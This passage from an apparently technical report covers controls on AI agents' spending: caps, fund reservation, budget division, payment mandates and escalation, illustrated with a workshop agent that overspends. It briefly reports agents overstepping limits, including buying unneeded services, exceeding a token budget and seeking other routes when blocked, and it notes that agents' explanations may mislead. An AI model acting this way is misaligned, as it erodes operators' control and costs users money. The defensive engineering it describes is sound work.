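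### What to leave to a person

A person should decide when the mandate is unclear, when important records are missing, or when the monitors disagree. Serious decisions should also go to a person, even if the monitors agree. *Write Once, Check Many* recommends that the person review the original trajectory instead of relying on a ledger. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

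People can't judge every action. In Anthropic's study of approval screens, paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Claude Code users reject just 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of the plans they see. Some of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, but the difference still suggests that the organizer would think harder about one question covering the whole footprint than about eight separate purchases.

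For the workshop, that question could begin with the organizer's request and the $400 limit, then give the projected total of $535. It could also list the purchases that the model couldn't connect to the request, with what each will cost by the end of the six weeks. Support chat would be listed at its full cost of $120, so the organizer can decide whether to keep it.

The organizer may not be the right person to judge every question. The support-chat key lets whoever holds it read and answer visitors' messages, and someone who runs workshops may not know what that access makes possible. The monitor should send the question about the key to someone who does, along with the provider's description of what the key allows.

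## Enforcing limits and responding to alarms

The agent can go on buying while the organizer decides whether to keep support chat, because an alarm only alerts people to the spending. To stop the spending, the operator needs control over the agent's money or access, and a plan for using that control without damaging half-finished work.

### Alerts and caps

OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes an alert, which sends a notification at an amount the customer chooses but lets requests continue, and a hard limit, which makes further requests fail once spending reaches the chosen amount. Customers can confuse the two. In *Project limits not being respected*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a customer who thought project budgets were hard limits tested one set at $1. A warning email arrived, but requests kept going through.

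Willison (2026), in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, argues that services should cap spending unless the customer opts out, because a warning sent at midnight does nothing until somebody reads it. He expects most businesses to prefer errors to a surprise bill of $10,000 or more, despite the usual objection that they don't want their applications to fail when a budget runs out. That seems right for an agent's new purchases, which can usually wait until morning, but it is less clear for a service that people already depend on.

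Spending caps became easier to get in 2026. Google Cloud launched one in July, and AWS followed in September, four months after the DN42 bill. AWS still offers its cap to only a limited number of customers. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists four services that customers can cap, including its Gemini models. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists standard monthly caps of $500 to $200,000, depending on the customer's tier, and customers can set lower ones. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a cap on a single agent session that covers model use, web searches and running time.

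| Cap | What it covers | What happens at the cap | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An organization or project, per month | Requests fail | Spending can slightly exceed the limit |
| Anthropic, monthly | An organization or workspace | Requests fail | A cap on the default workspace may miss agent sessions |
| Anthropic, session | One agent session | The session pauses and keeps its files | Requests already under way still finish |
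| Google Cloud | One service in one project, per month | New use of that service stops | Running servers and storage still cost money |
| AWS | One project, per month | All the project's resources stop | AWS deletes the data if nobody acts within 90 days |

None of these would enforce the workshop's $400 limit. A monthly cap resets each month, so a $400 cap would allow $800 on a six-week mandate that runs from one month into the next. Each cap also counts only one provider's charges, and the workshop agent buys from seven. The operator therefore has to enforce the limit at the payment card or through their own ledger.

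### How spending gets past a cap

A session can exceed its spending cap because the cost of a model request isn't known until the request finishes. Anthropic checks a session's total before each request and lets any request in progress finish. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) demonstrates this with a session that was capped at $0.10 and stopped at $0.12. When several agents work in parallel, each in its own thread, the excess can be as large as one request per thread, so a session with 20 threads could finish 20 requests after reaching its cap.

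When billing data arrives late, spending can exceed the cap. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, caps on Google's Gemini service take effect about ten minutes late, and customers pay for what they use in the meantime. One developer's charges grew by $200 in 20 minutes, so a ten-minute delay at that rate would cost about $100. For the accounting agent that spent $50,000 in under an hour, the same delay would cost more than $8,000. Google Cloud advises customers to set the cap slightly below their true limit.

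Some counters also reset before the task ends. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes a session budget whose counter expires after an hour by default. Docker points out that a $0.50 limit would not cap total spending if it reset with every message, but Docker's own counters reset when the server restarts.

If the software can't reach the ledger, it must either allow or block spending. Anthropic offers companies a gateway that allows requests by default in this case, so that a fault in record-keeping doesn't stop everyone's work. Customers can choose to block requests instead, which seems the better setting for purchases.

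Parallel actions can exceed a cap even when the ledger is accurate and up to date. Suppose the workshop agent has $100 left, and two sub-agents try to buy services for $60 and $70 at almost the same moment. If both check the ledger before either purchase is recorded, both purchases can go through, for a total of $130.

| Event | If each agent only checks the balance | If each agent reserves the price first |
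|---|---|---|
| First agent asks for $60 | $100 available, so allowed | $100 available, so allowed, and $60 set aside |
| Second agent asks for $70 | Still $100 available, so allowed | $40 available, so refused |
| Result | $130 spent | $60 spent |

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced this fault with three sub-agents that shared a budget of 60 units (each worth a thousandth of a cent). Each agent checked the balance, made a model call that cost 23 units, and then recorded the cost. All three passed the check before any cost appeared in the balance, so they spent 69 units. The agents overspent in all 30 trials, but in none of another 30 in which they reserved funds first. The trials were nearly identical, so they demonstrate the fault but don't measure how often it occurs in practice. Khan also found the fault in 11 entries of a catalogue of budget problems that developers had reported.

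### Reserving funds before each action

Let B be the cap, S the amount already spent, and H the amount held for actions in progress. An action that could cost up to m may start only if

S + H + m ≤ B.

The software then adds m to H before the action begins. When the actual cost is known, the software subtracts m from H and adds the actual cost to S. The check and the addition to H must happen as one indivisible step, or two agents could both pass the check before either reserves anything. Spending can't exceed B as long as every charge goes through this check and no action costs more than its m.

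For a subscription, m should include every renewal due before the mandate ends. Under that rule, the workshop agent's $50 page design would have failed the check on day 8. The agent would have stayed within its limit, but because it had already bought unnecessary visitor statistics, it couldn't have bought the design the site needed. Sending a failed reservation to the organizer is therefore better than refusing the purchase outright.

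Reservations must also keep spending within the limit when messages are lost. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes two agents that are each allowed to make one payment. Agent B makes its payment. Agent A sends one but gets no reply, so the controlling software assumes that A has failed and gives A's allowance to B. B pays again, and then A's original payment goes through, making three payments when only two were authorized.

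Zhu and Wang's software keeps A's allowance reserved until the receiver proves whether the payment took place. If no proof arrives, the software retires the allowance permanently. *Agent libOS* (2026) similarly charges the maximum when it can't tell what an action used. Both rules protect the cap, but they can leave an agent unable to spend money it still has.

Reserving too much wastes capacity. Khan's default method reserved an average of 6.2 times the actual cost of each model call. In the test with the 60-unit budget, the three agents sharing the balance each had to reserve 31 units for a 23-unit call, so only one could start, although the budget would have covered two calls. A more exact method reserved about 1.0 to 1.1 times the actual cost but added one to two seconds to each call. Setting a maximum is hardest for reasoning models, since providers may charge for hidden reasoning that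 the output limit doesn't restrict, and much easier for purchases with a fixed price.

### Dividing a budget among agents

An operator can also avoid a shared balance by giving each sub-agent its own part of the budget. In Agent Contracts, Ye and Tan let an agent divide its budget R, a vector of resource limits, among sub-agents as long as

ΣRᵢ ≤ R_parent

for every resource. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10% to 15% for unexpected costs and returning whatever a sub-agent doesn't use to a common pool. *Concordat* (2026) enforces the division by subtracting the sub-agent's allowance from the parent's. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent that handed over −$50 would have gained $50.

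Ye and Tan combine all the resources and the time allowed, τ, into one measure of how close an agent is to any limit:

utilization(t) = max((t − t_start)/τ, maxᵢ cᵢ(t)/bᵢ).

On day 10, the workshop agent has used 24% of its time and 75% of its money, so its utilization is 75%. An alarm set at 80%, a threshold Ye and Tan give as an example, would not go off until the hosting renewed on day 31. If utilization is calculated from the projected total of $535 instead of past charges, it is already 134%.

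Ye and Tan tested the framework in four experiments with two small Gemini models.

| Experiment | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | One agent wrote code and another tested it, on 70 problems. With a contract they had 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and without one they had unlimited tokens and six rounds | Average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, and the success rate from 60.0% to 52.9% |
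| Research | Three agents researched, analysed and reported on 50 topics, with or without separate budgets and tool limits | The separate budgets never added up to more than the total |
| Crisis messages | Agents wrote urgent messages for 24 scenarios, with or without a quality target and a limit on rounds | Agents with the limits used 23% fewer tokens, at similar quality |
| Logic puzzles | A model attempted 50 puzzles with no, low or medium reasoning, and 30, 60 or 90 seconds | It solved 70%, 76% and 86% |

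The contract in the first experiment capped tokens, halved the number of rounds and told the agents how much budget remained, so the 90% saving was not the effect of the cap alone. Average use without a contract was already below 50,000 tokens, so the cap would not have affected a typical run. The variance fell by a factor of 525, which suggests that much of the saving came from avoiding a few very expensive runs. The fall in the success rate could be due to chance, but a real loss of several percentage points is also possible.

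The result of the research experiment applies to the budgets the agents received rather than the tokens they used. One agent had a budget of 40,000 tokens and used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. Dividing a budget correctly therefore limits total use only if each agent also stops at its own limit. None of the experiments involved buying services or opening accounts.

### TokenOps

Microsoft built TokenOps to control the cost of a whole run while it is in progress. It gives every model call in the run the same identifier, so calls by different agents count towards one budget. Before each call, ordinary code checks the cumulative cost, then allows, changes or refuses the call.

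At about 80% of the budget, TokenOps switches to a cheaper model and tells the agent to answer from what it already has. If the next call could cost more than the remaining budget, TokenOps shortens the permitted reply or stops the run. Once the run reaches the cap, TokenOps refuses all further calls until an operator resumes it. A separate rule detects when an action keeps producing the same result. TokenOps then sends the agent a correction, and stops the run if the repetition continues.

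An early version of Microsoft's spending limit passed every test but allowed twice the intended spending. A research agent and a summarizing agent ran as separate programs with separate counts, so each could spend the full $2 budget. Microsoft fixed this by moving the count to a shared ledger. By default, each program still reads a local copy and updates the ledger after each call, so agents working in parallel could briefly rely on an old total. A stricter setting reads the ledger before every call, which adds a network delay.

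In 27 trials, TokenOps cut the average cost of a run from $0.068 to $0.014. The number of runs that succeeded within the cap rose from 18 to 26. Part of that rise comes from the comparison itself, because nothing kept the runs without TokenOps below the cap. Microsoft acknowledges that TokenOps can't determine whether a run produced a correct answer. TokenOps also limits only the cost of running the agent, so the operator would need a separate control for purchases the agent makes with a card, such as a $60 subscription.

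### Limits in payment standards

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a standard from Google, lets a user set limits on an agent's purchases in advance. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a "mandate" as a signed authorization. An open payment mandate records the user's limits before the agent has chosen what to buy, while a closed one authorizes a specific amount for a specific checkout.

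According to Eco, a payments company, an open payment mandate can include a total budget, a range for single payments, permitted sellers, dates, and a maximum number of repeat payments. The agent signs each closed mandate itself, and the parties that verify the payment check that mandate against every limit in the open one.

A shop that sees only its own sale can check the size of that payment, but not whether the agent has already spent $350 elsewhere. The company that provides the payment credentials is better placed to keep a running total, if every purchase goes through it. Zhu and Wang describe the same weakness in AIP, an identity system for agents whose authorizations include a spending limit but no running balance. Two sub-agents with the same $100 authorization could together spend $200.

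The workshop organizer could sign an open payment mandate with a $400 budget that expires after six weeks. The receipts would also give the ledger evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's own reports. But a payment mandate wouldn't cover a free API token, so it can't replace a monitor that counts holdings.

### Choosing a response

The gentlest responses are also the easiest to reverse, so an operator can usually start with those.

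| Response | When it helps | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the agent down | Steady costs are a little too high | Spending continues |
| Pause new purchases | The need is unclear and existing services can keep running | Renewals and running servers still cost money |
| Ask the agent for an explanation | A purchase has no obvious purpose | The explanation may be wrong or misleading |
| Ask the user to extend the mandate | The task really needs more than the user allowed | The user may agree without much thought |
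| Revoke access | A key is dangerous or unused | Something may depend on the key |
| Undo acquisitions | A service is unneeded or a duplicate | The operator may lose data, and may not recover past charges |

This order doesn't suit every alarm. If a key could expose personal data, or the agent is about to pay a stranger, the operator should block access first and investigate afterwards.

AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* recommends gradual limits and approvals over immediate shutdown, so that agents can keep working at a reduced rate. AWS's project caps include optional steps like these. About seven days before a project would reach its limit, AWS stops new resources from starting. Two days later it pauses idle resources, and a day after that it pauses the most expensive active ones.

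Even these steps can do damage. AWS treats a server as idle if, over 14 days, it never uses more than 5% of its processor and handles less than 5 megabytes of traffic a day. A small registration site could easily meet both conditions before registration opens. "Pausing" an expensive model service can mean deleting a customized model, which the customer then has to train again. Operators should check what each provider means by a pause before relying on it.

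Stopping an agent between related steps can also leave work half finished. If it has moved half the registrations to a new database, neither database is complete. Anthropic's session cap reduces this risk by accepting the results of tool calls already in progress while refusing new work. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a gentler method, in which the model sees a running count of its remaining tokens and can finish in an orderly way. The model may exceed this budget when interrupting an action would do more harm than completing it, so the countdown works best as a warning before an enforced cap.

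A blocked agent may also look for another way to finish its task, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found. An operator who pauses purchases should therefore pause them for every sub-agent and payment method.

### When small extensions add up

If the organizer approves ten extensions of 10% each, the $400 limit grows to $1,037. Each request is small relative to the limit at the time, so a person who sees only the latest one can miss the total increase, just as a per-step gate would.

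Every request to raise the limit should show the original limit, all earlier extensions and the new projected total. The organizer can decide in advance how far the limit may rise before someone has to review the whole mandate. An extension should cover a named expense, so that the agent can't spend the money on something else. Anthropic's gateway records who changed each spending cap and the values before and after, which makes a gradual rise easier to find.

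Some limits stay off after a customer lifts them once. If a Google Cloud customer manually lifts a cap that has stopped a service, the cap won't stop that service again until the next month unless the customer raises the amount. Anthropic lets customers raise or lower a session's budget as often as they like, but a customer who removes the budget can't add another to that session.

Caps that are too low cause some of these requests. Avilla's session reached its $0.10 cap before producing a report. With the cap raised to $5.00, it resumed where it had stopped and finished at $1.83. AWS sets a minimum for its project limits so that normal variation is unlikely to trigger them. For the same reason, an operator should normally set a cap above the expected footprint. When agents on similar mandates keep needing extensions, the operator should review the estimate and not just approve the next request.

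### How the workshop case ends

Suppose the organizer and the operator first respond to the alarms on day 10. The operator blocks new charges to the agent's card. This doesn't affect the site, because the next renewal isn't due until day 31. The agent can keep handling registrations while the operator reviews the ledger.

The operator asks why the helper agent bought visitor statistics, and the agent replies that the organizer will want to know how many people visit the site. The hosting company's records show that the existing plan already includes visitor counts, so the $40 service is a duplicate. The operator cancels it well before it renews on day 36 and revokes its key.

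The hosting key has been idle since the agent published the new page design on day 8. The operator revokes the key but keeps the hosting. If the site needs a change later, the organizer can issue another key.

Keeping the support chat for the full six weeks would cost another $60, and somebody would have to answer the messages, so the organizer decides that visitors can send an email instead. The operator saves the existing messages, cancels the service and revokes the key that gave access to them. The ledger continues to count both cancelled services until their providers confirm that the accounts are closed.

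| | Day 10, before the response | After confirmed cancellations | Highest of 19 past runs at day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending so far | $300 | $300 | $210 |
| Accounts | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Live keys | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Monthly commitments | $235 | $135 | $110 |
| Projected total | $535 | $435 | Not recorded |

The four remaining subscriptions are all necessary, but their renewals would take the total $35 over the limit. The organizer approves one extension, to $435, for those renewals only. The operator then allows the card to pay those four companies and keeps other purchases blocked.

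On day 42, the operator exports the registrations and gives them to the organizer, then cancels the four subscriptions and revokes the last three keys. Otherwise the hosting would renew on day 61 and the other three subscriptions soon after, and the site would keep costing $135 a month after the workshop no longer needed it.
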